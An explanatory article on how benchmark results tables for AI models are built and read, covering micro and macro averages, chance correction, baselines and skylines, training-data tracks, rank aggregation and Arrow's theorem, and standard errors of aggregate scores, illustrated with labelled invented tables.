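# Reporting benchmark results across subtasks and tracks: averages, best baselines and skylines

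## What a benchmark results table contains

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers, and researchers use it to compare AI models. Most benchmarks for language models consist of several separately scored parts called subtasks, such as a test of one grammatical phenomenon or a question-answering dataset. Papers usually report the results in a table with a row for each system, a column for each subtask and a column for the average.

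Some rows give reference scores for comparison. A baseline is a simple or already known system that a new one ought to beat. A skyline, such as a far larger model or human performance, is meant to show what more resources could achieve. Competitions often split the table into blocks, one for each track, which is a division with its own rules, mostly about what training data a team may use.

*Summary of the ChinaVoices Challenge 2026* (Liao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) contains tables of results from a competition in processing Chinese dialect speech, including how accurately each system identified 16 dialects from recordings. The second-place system averaged 78.47%, but its scores on single dialects ranged from 99.98% on Cantonese to 23.57% on Kejia (Hakka). Someone who plans to use the system with Hakka speakers needs the Kejia score, while someone choosing one system for all 16 dialects will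 look at the average first.

### Two ways to average

Here is an invented table. Every item is a question with two possible answers, and the scores are percentages of correct answers.

| | A (1,000 items) | B (100 items) | C (100 items) | Macro average | Micro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skyline | 96 | 90 | 84 | 90.0 | 94.5 |
| System X | 90 | 50 | 52 | 64.0 | 83.5 |
| System Y | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70.0 | 77.5 |
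| Baseline | 70 | 55 | 55 | 60.0 | 67.5 |

The macro average is the mean of the subtask scores, so each subtask counts equally whatever its size. X scores (90 + 50 + 52) / 3 = 64.0, and Y scores (80 + 70 + 60) / 3 = 70.0. The micro average is the percentage of correct answers across all items. X answers 900 + 50 + 52 = 1,002 of the 1,200 items correctly, or 83.5%, and Y answers 800 + 70 + 60 = 930, or 77.5%. Y is six points ahead of X on the macro average but six points behind on the micro average.

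Both averages are valid. The micro average is the chance that a system is right on an item drawn at random from the whole pool. The macro average is the chance that it is right on an item drawn at random from a randomly chosen subtask. X is ahead only on subtask A, which carries five sixths of the weight in the micro average and one third in the macro average.

X also beats the baseline on both averages, but the averages don't show that it scores below the baseline on B and C, and no better than chance on B.

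A micro average makes sense when the number of items in each subtask reflects how often that kind of task comes up in use, but the number often depends on how much data happened to exist. GLUE, an influential benchmark of nine English subtasks drawn from existing datasets, has test sets ranging from 146 to 391,000 items (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018). Pooling all the items would give about 92% of the weight to the largest subtask, which asks whether two questions on the website Quora mean the same thing. The GLUE leaderboard uses the macro average instead, so one item in the 146-item subtask moves the average as much as roughly 2,700 Quora items.

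The terms "micro average" and "macro average" come from text classification, where the units are usually classes. The survey *Text Classification Algorithms* (2019) describes the micro average as a per-document average and the macro average as a per-category one. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 100 items in three classes, 80 of them classified correctly. Recall is the share of true cases that the classifier finds. Its micro average in this example is 80.0%, and its macro average is lower, at 74.4%, because the classifier finds only half of the items in one class.

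The choice between a micro and a macro average does not always change the ranking. *TaxoBench* (2026) tests whether AI research agents can find the papers that an expert survey covers. The best agent's recall is 20.92% when all papers are pooled (micro) and 22.14% when every survey counts equally (macro), and the agents rank in the same order either way. The table with these figures uses a micro average for recall but a macro average for precision (the share of retrieved papers that belong in the survey), so readers cannot assume that a table uses the same average for every metric.

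Many benchmarks average scores in two steps. The ChineseBabyLM Challenge, which asks teams to train language models on at most 102 million Chinese words, has three groups of tasks: eight on language understanding, four on the structure and sound of Chinese characters, and two that compare models with brain scans. In *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge*, Song, Qian and colleagues (2026) took the mean within each group and then the mean of the three groups, so that the largest group would not count most just because it has more tasks. As a result, each brain-scan task weighs four times as much as each language-understanding task. Any single number computed from several subtask scores, weighted or not, is called an aggregate score. Nearly all aggregate scores in benchmark results tables are arithmetic means of some kind.

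### What the scores measure

The most common metric is accuracy, the share of items a system gets right. Accuracy is hard to interpret without the chance level, the score that random guessing would get. The chance level is 50% with two answer options and 25% with four. *BabyBabelLM* (2025), a project that trains small models in many languages, lists chance levels in a "Random" row, with values from 10% to 50% across subtasks. The project's Chinese model scores 82.6 on a subtask with a chance level of 14.3 and 48.7 on one with a chance level of 50. The model has shown no ability on the second subtask, but its score there would still add almost 49 points to the sum used to calculate an ordinary average.

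Some researchers correct for this before averaging. Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, rescaled each score *s* against its chance level *b*:

rescaled score = (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

After rescaling, random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. An accuracy of 60% on two-option questions and 40% on four-option questions both become 0.2. Rescaled scores look low to anyone used to raw accuracy. For example, the best Arabic model in the paper has an aggregate of 0.161.

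Accuracy has another weakness when one answer is much more common than the others. In GLUE's smallest subtask, a program that always gives the most common answer scores 65.1%, and none of the models that Wang and colleagues tested did better. For such unbalanced subtasks, benchmarks often use other metrics, such as F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or the Matthews correlation, which uses all four counts of a yes-or-no test: true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN).

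Matthews correlation = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

It runs from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means every answer is right, 0 means the answers are no better than uninformed guessing, and −1 means every answer is wrong. A program that always says "yes" gets 0 by convention, however often "yes" is correct.

Other subtasks have no right or wrong answers to count. One GLUE subtask asks for a similarity rating between 1 and 5, and its score is the correlation between the model's ratings and human ones. Some newer benchmarks measure how well a model's predictions track human reading times or brain activity, and these scores tend to be small even for good models. A results table in *Mask and You Shall Receive* (2025) lists the same model at 71.4 on a grammar test and 3.5 on a reading-time test.

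Benchmarks mix metrics because each one suits its subtask, but this causes a problem in the average column. One of the simplest models in the GLUE paper scores 0.0 on the subtask measured by Matthews correlation and 65.1 on the unbalanced subtask measured by accuracy. Neither score is better than an uninformed guess would get, yet they enter the macro average as 0.0 and 65.1.

Scores also vary more between systems on some metrics than on others. Among the top ten systems in the ChineseBabyLM Challenge, the brain-scan scores all lie within one point of each other, while the character scores range from 52.70 to 91.56. The character tasks therefore affect the ranking far more, although each group has a third of the formal weight.

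A table can also mix results from different testing methods. In zero-shot scoring, the model gets no examples of the task, and the tester often just checks whether it assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence in a pair. In-context learning adds a few solved examples to the model's input without changing the model. Fine-tuning trains the model further on labelled examples of the task before testing.

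BabyLM is a yearly competition in training language models on small amounts of text. Its 2026 evaluation combines zero-shot and fine-tuned subtasks with measures of human likeness, as *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes. Combining them does little harm as long as every model in a given column is tested the same way. In the competition's first edition, however, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues tested their largest reference model on the GLUE tasks by in-context learning, whereas the competitors had fine-tuned theirs (*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, 2025). The gap between those rows reflects the test procedure as well as the models.

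### Baselines and skylines

A baseline row lets the reader judge whether a new system improves on something already available. In ChinaVoices, the organisers fine-tuned a public speech model on permitted data and published the recipe. This baseline identified dialects with 53.62% accuracy, and all eight systems eligible under the restricted-data rules beat it. In the companion speech transcription task, two of eleven systems did not beat the baseline.

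A win over a baseline means more when the baseline is strong. The organisers of BabyLM 2026 planned to offer both a weak baseline, GPT-2 Small, which they describe as naive, and a stronger one based on an earlier winning entry (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). When there are several baselines, a table often prints only the highest-scoring one, called the "best baseline".

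A skyline row shows how much room for improvement is left. Warstadt and colleagues used Llama 2 70B as a skyline in a competition that allowed at most 100 million words of training data. That model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Speech researchers also call a skyline a "topline". The toplines in *The Zero Resource Speech Benchmark 2021* (2020) include a text model whose training data was 3,000 times larger than the transcripts of the benchmark's speech recordings. Another topline had no such advantage in quantity, but it learned from correct phonetic transcriptions, while the baselines worked from audio.

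Competitors can score above a skyline, despite the name. Song and colleagues list two public models that exceed their data limit and call them "external reference points". On language understanding, the better of the two scored 66.00, and no competitor scored above 60.99. On the character tasks, the better one scored 61.24, while the winning team scored 91.56 after adding facts about the pronunciation and structure of characters to its training text.

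### Tracks

Organisers create training-data tracks mainly to separate the effect of a method from the effect of more data. If a team wins with a new architecture and ten times as much text as its rivals, its win is weak evidence that the architecture is better. According to the survey *Multimodal Machine Translation through Visuals and Speech* (2019), a competition for the best possible result needs only a common test set, and further restrictions may even hinder it, but a fair comparison between architectures needs strict limits on training data.

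Limiting training time and resources is a second reason. *Findings of the IWSLT 2024 Evaluation Campaign* (2024), which reports on a speech translation competition, explains that its "constrained" condition keeps both manageable. That condition allows no pretrained language models. A middle condition allows those on a short list, and the unconstrained condition allows everything except the test data.

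The meaning of "constrained" varies between competitions. In the machine translation contest behind *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), a constrained system may use only public data and models, may have at most 20 billion parameters and must have openly licensed weights. All other systems are unconstrained, including those whose makers have not disclosed how they trained them. The meaning of "track" varies too. Song and colleagues use it for their three groups of tasks, which are sets of columns unrelated to training-data rules.

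Tracks usually share a test, but the difference between their results may not measure the value of extra data. *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (2019) reports two tracks with identical evaluation but compares systems only within each. Liao and colleagues warn that few teams entered their open-data track, and that its results are better evidence of what complete systems can reach under looser rules than of the average benefit of outside data.

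The winning score in dialect identification was 83.19% with restricted data and 80.03% with open data. In transcription, the winner cut its character error rate (lower is better) from 11.08% with restricted data to 7.42% with open data, but three other teams that entered both transcription tracks did slightly worse with open data.

Even a single track controls only some of the differences between entries. The restricted ChinaVoices track limits the data that teams may use, but each team still chooses its own mixture from that data. Teams can also use different amounts of computing power unless the rules cap it separately.

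### Kinds of evidence

Mathematics can show that a reversal like the one between X and Y is possible, and under what conditions it must happen. We need to study real tables to find out how common such reversals are and how often these features mislead readers. Following a single competition over several years shows how organisers choose their averages, baselines and tracks, and what happens when they change them, though one competition may not be typical.

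Researchers can re-analyze published scores to count how often a ranking changes when the aggregate is computed differently, but they have to accept the scores as published, including any from a badly tuned baseline. To find out whether a lead came from the method, they have to retrain the systems with equal tuning or equal data, which takes a lot of compute and so covers few systems at a time. Surveys of leaderboards and papers can show how widespread a reporting practice is, but are less able to show how much it distorts any particular result.

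## What the mathematics of averaging implies

The micro and macro averages are both weighted sums. Number the subtasks 1 to *k*, write *x*ᵢ for system X's score on subtask *i*, and give that subtask a weight *w*ᵢ. No weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1. Then

aggregate score of X = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*x*ₖ = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

For the macro average every weight is 1/*k*. For the micro average *w*ᵢ is the subtask's share of all test items.

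### Where a lead comes from

Subtracting Y's aggregate from X's gives

lead of X over Y = Σ *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)

One system's average lead over another depends only on the differences between their subtask scores, not on how high both score. In the invented table above, X minus Y is +10 on subtask A, −20 on B and −8 on C. X trails Y by 6 points when each subtask has a weight of one third, but leads by 6 under the micro weights of 5/6, 1/12 and 1/12.

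A subtask on which all systems score the same has no effect on the ranking, whatever its weight. In the ChineseBabyLM Challenge, the top ten systems score nearly alike on the brain-scan group, so it can add at most a third of a point to any lead among them, whereas the character group can add about 13 points.

In university league tables and national development indices, as in benchmarks, indicators with equal weights can have unequal influence on the average. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a dean who rates staff by the plain mean of three indicators: publications, teaching and administration. Suppose the indicators are uncorrelated, and publications have a variance of 7 across the staff while the other two have a variance of 1. The squared correlation with the final rating is then 0.778 for publications and only 0.111 for each of the others. Dividing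 each indicator by its standard deviation fixes this, but correlations between indicators can still distort the rating. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 with each other and not at all with publications, their squared correlations with the rating are 0.657 each, against 0.227 for publications. For the same reason, the average on a benchmark with several similar grammar subtasks and one unrelated reasoning subtask would depend more on grammar than on reasoning.

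The weights set exact exchange rates between subtasks. The ratio *w*ᵢ/*w*ⱼ is the number of points a system must gain on subtask *j* to make up for losing one point on subtask *i*. In the micro average of the invented table, a system must gain ten points on B to make up for losing one point on A.

We can also work out how much weight a subtask needs before two systems swap places. Let *d*₁ be X's lead over Y on one subtask and *d*₂ its average lead on the rest, with the proportions among the rest held fixed. If the first subtask has weight *w*,

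lead of X over Y = *w* *d*₁ + (1 − *w*) *d*₂

Setting this to zero gives the break-even weight:

*w*\* = *d*₂ / (*d*₂ − *d*₁)

For subtask A, *d*₁ is 10 and, if B and C share the remaining weight equally, *d*₂ is the mean of −20 and −8, or −14. The break-even weight is then −14/−24, or 58.3%, which lies between A's weights in the macro and micro averages. It rises to 66.7% if all of the remainder goes to B and falls to 44.4% if all of it goes to C. So Y leads whenever A has less than 44.4% of the weight and X leads whenever A has more than 66.7%, however the remainder is divided.

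A break-even weight between 0 and 1 exists only when *d*₁ and *d*₂ have opposite signs. If one system is at least as good as another on every subtask, no choice of weights can give it a lower average.

When subtasks fall into three groups, each set of group weights is a point in a triangle, and a chart can show which system leads at each point. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, drew such charts for an image benchmark with 19 subtasks and greyed out the areas where the lead was too small to trust. A model that ranked sixth on the plain average came first wherever one group of subtasks had most of the weight.

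### What rescaling does to the weights

Subtracting the chance level from a subtask's scores doesn't change a ranking by arithmetic mean, because the same number comes off every system's score. The division in the formula (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*) can change it, since it stretches the differences:

rescaled difference = (*x* − *y*) / (1 − *b*)

Rescaling for chance doubles differences on two-option questions and increases those on four-option questions by a third, so a two-option subtask gets one and a half times the weight of a four-option one. Suppose V is 4 points ahead of W on a four-option subtask and 3 points behind on a two-option one. V leads by half a point on the raw average. After rescaling, V is 5.3 points ahead on the first subtask and 6 behind on the second, so W leads by a third of a point on average.

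The extra weight makes sense if a system knows a share *q* of the answers and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then *q* + (1 − *q*)*b*, and solving for *q* gives the rescaled score. On two-option questions, one point of accuracy therefore corresponds to two points of *q*. Real systems fit this description only roughly, because they can rule out some options without knowing the answer, or do worse than chance on questions designed to mislead.

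Some index builders instead rescale by the observed scores. Min-max normalisation subtracts the lowest score on a subtask and divides by the gap between the highest and the lowest. Standardisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Paruolo and colleagues point out that standardisation works less well with very skewed scores, and that its results are hard to compare from year to year if the mean and deviation change. Both methods can also inflate small differences. Under min-max normalisation of those ten ChineseBabyLM systems, one point on brain scans would count at least 38 times as much as one point on characters, even if the brain-scan differences were mostly noise. When the highest and lowest scores come from the systems in the table, a new entrant can change the scale and so reverse the order of two others.

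Dividing by a baseline score also changes the weights. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of seven research tasks for AI agents, reports the mean relative improvement over a baseline, (*s* − baseline) / baseline. Raising a score from 10 to 15 counts as 0.5, while raising one from 80 to 90 counts as 0.125. The weaker the baseline on a task, the more the task counts. For metrics where lower is better, *1GC-7RC* reverses the sign of the difference, which caps the gain at 1 if the metric cannot go below zero. Cutting an error to a tenth of the baseline therefore counts as 0.9, but multiplying a score by ten counts as 9.

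### Compensation

A weighted sum is compensatory, meaning that a gain on one subtask can offset a failure on another. In the invented table, X beats the baseline because its 20-point gain on A outweighs its losses of 5 points on B and 3 on C. X would score below the baseline only if A had less than a sixth of the weight.

Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, a study of ways to rank systems, question whether strength on one task should make up for weakness on another. Other kinds of mean allow less of it. With equal weights, the geometric mean is the *k*-th root of the product of the scores, and the harmonic mean is *k* divided by the sum of their reciprocals, 1/*x*ᵢ. The strictest choice is the minimum, which ignores everything except the worst subtask. Here are two invented systems:

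| | Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 90, 90, 30 | 70.0 | 62.4 | 54.0 | 30 |
| Steady | 68, 68, 68 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 68 |

Uneven leads only on the arithmetic mean. Even if it scored 100 on both of its strong subtasks, its geometric mean would be 66.9 and its harmonic mean 56.3, both below Steady's 68. It has to improve on the weak subtask to catch up on either mean. A small gain there raises its geometric mean three times as much as an equal gain on a strong subtask, and its harmonic mean nine times as much.

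The right mean depends on what the system is for. If users bring one task at a time and all mistakes are equally serious, the arithmetic mean, weighted by how often each task comes up, is the expected share of successes, so a strong subtask can make up for a weak one. If a job has several steps that must all succeed, and failures are independent, the chance of success is the product of the accuracies, and the geometric mean ranks systems in the same order. The minimum suits someone who doesn't know which subtask they will need and wants to guard against the worst case.

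The choice of mean can change how models rank on real scores. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, compared four language models on question answering in several languages, simulating 1,000 repetitions of the test. One model scored higher than another in 75.5% of the repetitions under the arithmetic mean, but lower in 94.9% under the geometric mean.

The geometric mean also has drawbacks. A single zero makes the whole average zero, so a model with a Matthews correlation of 0 on one subtask would tie with a model that scored 0 on every subtask. Negative scores, which are common after subtracting chance, can leave it undefined. Moving the zero point of the scale can also change which system ranks first. Suppose one system scores 60 and 90 on two subtasks with a chance level of 50, and another scores 72 and 74. Their geometric means are 73.5 and 73.0. If the scores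 are rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100, the first system has 20 and 80 and the second has 44 and 48. The geometric means are then 40.0 and 46.0, which puts the second system ahead. The first system has the higher arithmetic mean both before and after rescaling.

### Fleming and Wallace against Smith

Computer engineers argued in the 1980s about which of these means should summarise how fast a machine ran a set of test programs. They often divided each running time by that of a reference machine and took the arithmetic mean of the ratios. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, argued that this leads to mistaken conclusions and that normalised results should be averaged with the geometric mean instead.

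The arithmetic mean of relative running times can make either of two machines look slower, depending on which one is the reference. For example, machine A runs two programs in 10 and 100 seconds, and machine B runs them in 20 and 50. Relative to A, B's times are 2 and 0.5, with a mean of 1.25, so B looks 25% slower. Relative to B, A's times are 0.5 and 2, so A looks 25% slower. The geometric mean of the ratios is 1 in both cases. It gives the same comparison whichever machine is the reference, because the geometric mean of the ratios equals the ratio of the geometric means of the two machines' times.

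But B is faster at this work. It takes 70 seconds to finish both programs, while A takes 110. They would tie only if the first program ran five times for every run of the second, in which case each machine would take 150 seconds.

Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, made this objection in general form. Smith's premise was that the time needed for a given amount of work is the ultimate measure of performance, so a summary of times should be proportional to total time and a summary of speeds inversely proportional to it. Smith tested the means on three invented computers and two programs of 100 million operations each. The speeds are in millions of operations per second:

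| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1, seconds | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Program 2, seconds | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Total seconds | 1,001 | 110 | 40 |
| Arithmetic mean speed | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean speed | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean speed | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

Computer 1 has by far the highest arithmetic mean speed, but its total time is 25 times that of computer 3. Only the harmonic mean agrees with total time. When the programs do equal amounts of work, the harmonic mean of their speeds is the total number of operations divided by the total time, which is also how one calculates the speed of a single program.

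Smith also reworked a table from Fleming and Wallace's own article, in which one program makes up 60% of the workload and another 40%. Processor Y is the slowest of three by the weighted arithmetic mean of the times (38, against 28 and 32) but the fastest by the weighted geometric mean (23.0, against 26.4 and 30.3). Smith called the geometric mean consistent but "consistently wrong", and recommended adding up the times first and dividing by a reference machine afterwards, if at all. The disagreement was smaller than this suggests, because Fleming and Wallace had used the same table to argue that one can add raw times and then normalise.

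Smith's argument is convincing when there is a total that people care about and a known workload. For a benchmark scored entirely by accuracy, the number of correct answers is such a total, though the mix of items may not match real use. A table that combines accuracy with correlations and reading-time measures has no such total. The geometric mean is then useful because multiplying all scores on a subtask by a constant doesn't change its ranking, so the choice of unit doesn't matter. Adding a constant to those scores can change the ranking, however, whereas the arithmetic mean's ranking can change with multiplication but not with addition. A geometric mean of speed ratios also makes sense if one treats the programs as a sample from a larger population and wants to know the typical ratio.

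Fleming and Wallace's warning applies to the average in *1GC-7RC*, which is an arithmetic mean of baseline-relative results. Every agent is compared with the same baselines, so the table is internally consistent, but different baselines could change the ranking.

### Combining ranks instead of scores

Another way to handle differing units is to rank the systems on each subtask and discard the scores. The usual reason, given in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023), is that metrics have different ranges, some have no upper limit, and rescaling may not capture how hard each task is.

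The best-known method of rank aggregation is the Borda count. With *m* systems, the best one on a subtask gets *m* − 1 points, the next gets *m* − 2, and so on down to 0 for the last. A system's total is the sum of its points over all *k* subtasks. If there are no ties, its points on a subtask equal the number of rivals it beats there, so dividing its total by (*m* − 1) × *k* gives its mean win rate, the average share of rivals it beats. The two methods therefore always produce the same ranking. Several public leaderboards use mean win rate.

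Ranks don't show the size of a win. Y beats X on two of the three subtasks in the invented table, and the Borda count would be 2 to 1 whether Y's margins were 20 and 8 points or a tenth of a point each. Longjohn and colleagues note that average ranks reward slight edges on many tasks and only lightly penalise a large gap on one. A good result on one subtask can therefore still compensate for a bad one on another, but the compensation is measured in rank positions instead of points.

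Ranks also make the order of two systems depend on who else is in the table. Suppose systems P, Q and R compete on five subtasks:

| | Three subtasks | Two subtasks | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place (2 points) | P | Q | Q: 7 |
| Second place (1 point) | Q | R | P: 6 |
| Third place (0 points) | R | P | R: 2 |

Without R, P beats Q on three of the five subtasks. With R included, Q wins by 7 points to 6, though no subtask scores have changed and R never beats Q. R finishes between Q and P on two subtasks, which doubles Q's lead over P in points on those two. P still beats each rival on three subtasks. The result also depends on how many points each rank earns. Under plurality, which counts only first places, P wins with three.

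Averages of raw scores don't have this problem, because adding R doesn't change the averages of P and Q. Rofin and colleagues added systems one at a time to the 30-system GLUE leaderboard and found that newcomers affected the Borda order about eight times per run but never affected the order by arithmetic mean.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method based on rankings alone can avoid every problem of this kind. Arrow's theorem is about voters who rank candidates. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply it to benchmarks by treating subtasks as voters and models as candidates. With at least three systems and at least two subtasks, no rule for turning subtask rankings into an overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

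- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of subtask rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is a complete ranking without cycles, though it may contain ties.
- Weak Pareto: if every subtask places one system above another, the overall ranking does too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two systems depends only on how each subtask orders those two.
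- Non-dictatorship: there is no single subtask whose strict preferences always decide the overall order.

The Borda count fails the independence condition, as P and Q show. Pairwise majority, which places one system above another if it wins on more subtasks, meets that condition but can produce a cycle. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example that compares models by accuracy, running time and output length on a set of logic questions, with these three metrics in place of subtasks. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so no ranking agrees with all three results.

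The theorem does not imply that every overall ranking is arbitrary. It does not cover the arithmetic mean, which uses the sizes of scores as well as their order, but the mean assumes that a point on one subtask is comparable to a point on another. The theorem also does not imply that a rank-based method will fail on a particular table, because universal domain requires the rule to work for every conceivable pattern, including patterns that never occur in practice.

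Gordienko and colleagues address this last point by describing patterns under which pairwise majority meets all the other conditions. One is near-agreement, where any two rankings differ on at most one pair of systems. In another, called single-peaked, the systems can be placed on a line, for example from small to large, and each metric ranks one point on the line highest and systems lower the further they are from it. With an odd number of metrics, this rules out cycles. When they combined three accuracy metrics, pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking every time. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, it did so in 80.84% of cases. Rank aggregation is therefore safest when the subtasks mostly agree, but the choice of method also matters least in those cases.

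### How noisy an average is

So far the scores have counted as exact, but a test contains only some of the items it could have contained. The standard error is the typical size of the resulting random error. For an accuracy *s* on *n* independent items it is

standard error = √[*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*]

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing it next to every score and derives it by treating the items as a random draw from a much larger pool. To get from subtasks to an average, we add variances, which are squared standard errors. If the errors on different subtasks are independent, the variance of a weighted sum is the sum of the subtask variances, each multiplied by its squared weight. For the macro average of *k* accuracies this gives

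standard error of macro average = (1/*k*) × √[Σ *s*ᵢ(1 − *s*ᵢ) / *n*ᵢ]

Each term in the variance of the macro average is divided by the subtask's number of items, so small subtasks contribute the largest terms. Suppose X scores 90% on subtask A, which has 1,000 items, and 50% and 52% on two subtasks of 100 items each. The standard errors are 0.9, 5.0 and 5.0 points, and the macro average has a standard error of 2.4. The two small subtasks hold a sixth of the items but produce 98% of the variance. Enlarging subtask A to 10,000 items would leave the standard error at 2.4, while adding 100 items to each of the others would cut it to 1.7. The micro average has a standard error of 1.0 because it gives the small, noisy subtasks little weight.

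Longjohn and colleagues give a more extreme example with subtasks of 200, 10,000 and 20,000 items. Model B is truly 2.5 points better than model A on the smallest subtask and equal to it on the others. In their simulated test, B scored 7.5 points higher on the smallest subtask and the same on the others, which put it 2.5 points ahead on the macro average. The 95% confidence interval for that lead ran from −1.0 to 5.9 points, with almost all of the uncertainty coming from the 200-item subtask. The test therefore failed to separate the models despite having 30,200 items.

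The authors then fitted a Bayesian model, which combines the test results with prior expectations, and the interval narrowed to between 0.3 and 2.1 points in B's favour. However, their prior counted as much as about 4,000 items per model, and its expected lead for B was 2.5 points. A prior can make the estimate for a small subtask more stable, but most of the evidence for B here came from the prior.

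Dividing by 1 − *b* scales a subtask's standard error and its score differences by the same factor, so chance correction doubles both on two-option questions, where *b* is 0.5.

To judge a ranking, we need the standard error of the lead instead of that of each average:

variance of lead = variance of X + variance of Y − 2 × covariance of X and Y

The covariance is positive when both systems tend to do worse on the same items, as is usual when they are scored on the same test. Y leads X by 6.0 points on the macro average. If we ignore the covariance, the standard error of the lead is 3.3 and the 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 12.4, which includes zero. If the two averages have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 2.3 and the interval is 1.4 to 10.6. Whether the table supports a ranking therefore depends on item-level results that papers seldom print, so Miller advises authors to publish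 the paired differences and their standard errors.

Miller also gives a formula for how many items a test needs. Detecting a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, takes about 969 independent items if the variance of the per-item difference is 1/9. Under the same assumptions, a subtask with 100 items can reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more.

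These formulas give too small a standard error when items are related. A reading test may ask many questions about the same passage, and a system that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller's clustered standard error corrects for this by adding the covariances between items in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that implements clustered errors, paired comparisons and related methods for language model tests.

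Whole subtasks can be related too, for example when two of them consist of different questions about the same images. The variance of the average then includes a term 2*w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ × covariance for every pair of subtasks, and positive covariances increase that variance. *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret ultrasound images, accounts for this by redrawing the test items at random 2,000 times and recalculating the average each time. Scores on subtasks that share a test set then rise and fall together, as they would in a new test.

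The calculations so far estimate how much the average would change with different items in the same subtasks, but it could also change with different subtasks. If the subtasks are a random sample of those the benchmark might have included, the standard error is the standard deviation of the subtask scores divided by √*k*. X's scores of 90, 50 and 52 have a standard deviation of 22.5, which gives a standard error of 13.0 points instead of 2.4. The standard error of Y's 6.0-point lead is 8.7 points, so three subtasks are very weak evidence about which system would do better on a fourth.

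Sälevä and colleagues found a similar gap in real data. In their question-answering test, each model's scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 12 points across languages, while random variation within a language averaged 0.7 to 1.5 points. Running the same tasks more often doesn't reduce the variation between languages. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an example with 20 tasks in which treating every run as a separate task makes the standard error shrink indefinitely as runs accumulate. The correct standard error levels off because there are still only 20 tasks.

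Some recent benchmarks use the wider error. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, runs each model five times on each of up to 100 tasks, takes the macro average, and calculates the interval shown on its public leaderboard from the variation between tasks. For claims that one model beats another, it uses paired tests on the same tasks. The wider error is reasonable for 100 tasks of one kind, but harder to defend for a benchmark with nine subtasks, each chosen to test something different, because those subtasks are not a random sample. The narrower error is appropriate for a claim about those nine subtasks, but a claim about language ability in general has no reliable error bar.

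## How best-baseline and skyline comparisons are constructed

A system's lead depends on the reference row used for comparison, as well as on weights and noise. Many papers report a lead over the "best baseline", which can mean at least three things.

### Three meanings of "best baseline"

This invented table has three baselines and a new system. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| | A | B | C | Macro average |
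|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline 1 | 80 | 60 | 55 | 65.0 |
| Baseline 2 | 70 | 72 | 50 | 64.0 |
| Baseline 3 | 65 | 58 | 66 | 63.0 |
| Best baseline per subtask | 80 | 72 | 66 | 72.7 |
| Best baseline per item | 92 | 88 | 84 | 88.0 |
| New system | 78 | 68 | 64 | 70.0 |

The overall best baseline is the real system with the highest aggregate score, here Baseline 1. The new system's aggregate score is 5.0 points higher, so it is the better choice for someone who needs one system for all three subtasks and cares equally about each. Baseline 1 is still better on subtask A.

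The best baseline per subtask is a composite of the highest baseline score in each column. No single baseline matches its average of 72.7, and the new system scores below it on every subtask. The composite is the right comparison for claiming the best known result on a particular subtask, but it is too strict for claiming the best single system. Someone who always knows which subtask an input belongs to could match the composite, but would have to run all three baselines.

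The best baseline per item counts an item as correct if at least one baseline gets it right. Reaching that score would require knowing in advance which baseline to trust on each item, so it is an upper limit for methods that choose among the baselines' answers and is more like a skyline than a baseline. Lucky guesses also inflate the score. If seven systems guess independently on questions with two options, at least one is right 99.2% of the time.

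Researchers in algorithm selection have separate names for two of these references. They study hard computational problems, such as deciding whether a logical formula can be true, for which several solver programs exist. A selector predicts which solver will do best on each problem. *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff, 2018) defines the "single best solver" as the one that performs best over all training problems, and the "virtual best solver" as a perfect selector that picks the best solver for every problem with no overhead. The single best solver represents the performance possible without selection, and the virtual best solver represents the most that selection could achieve.

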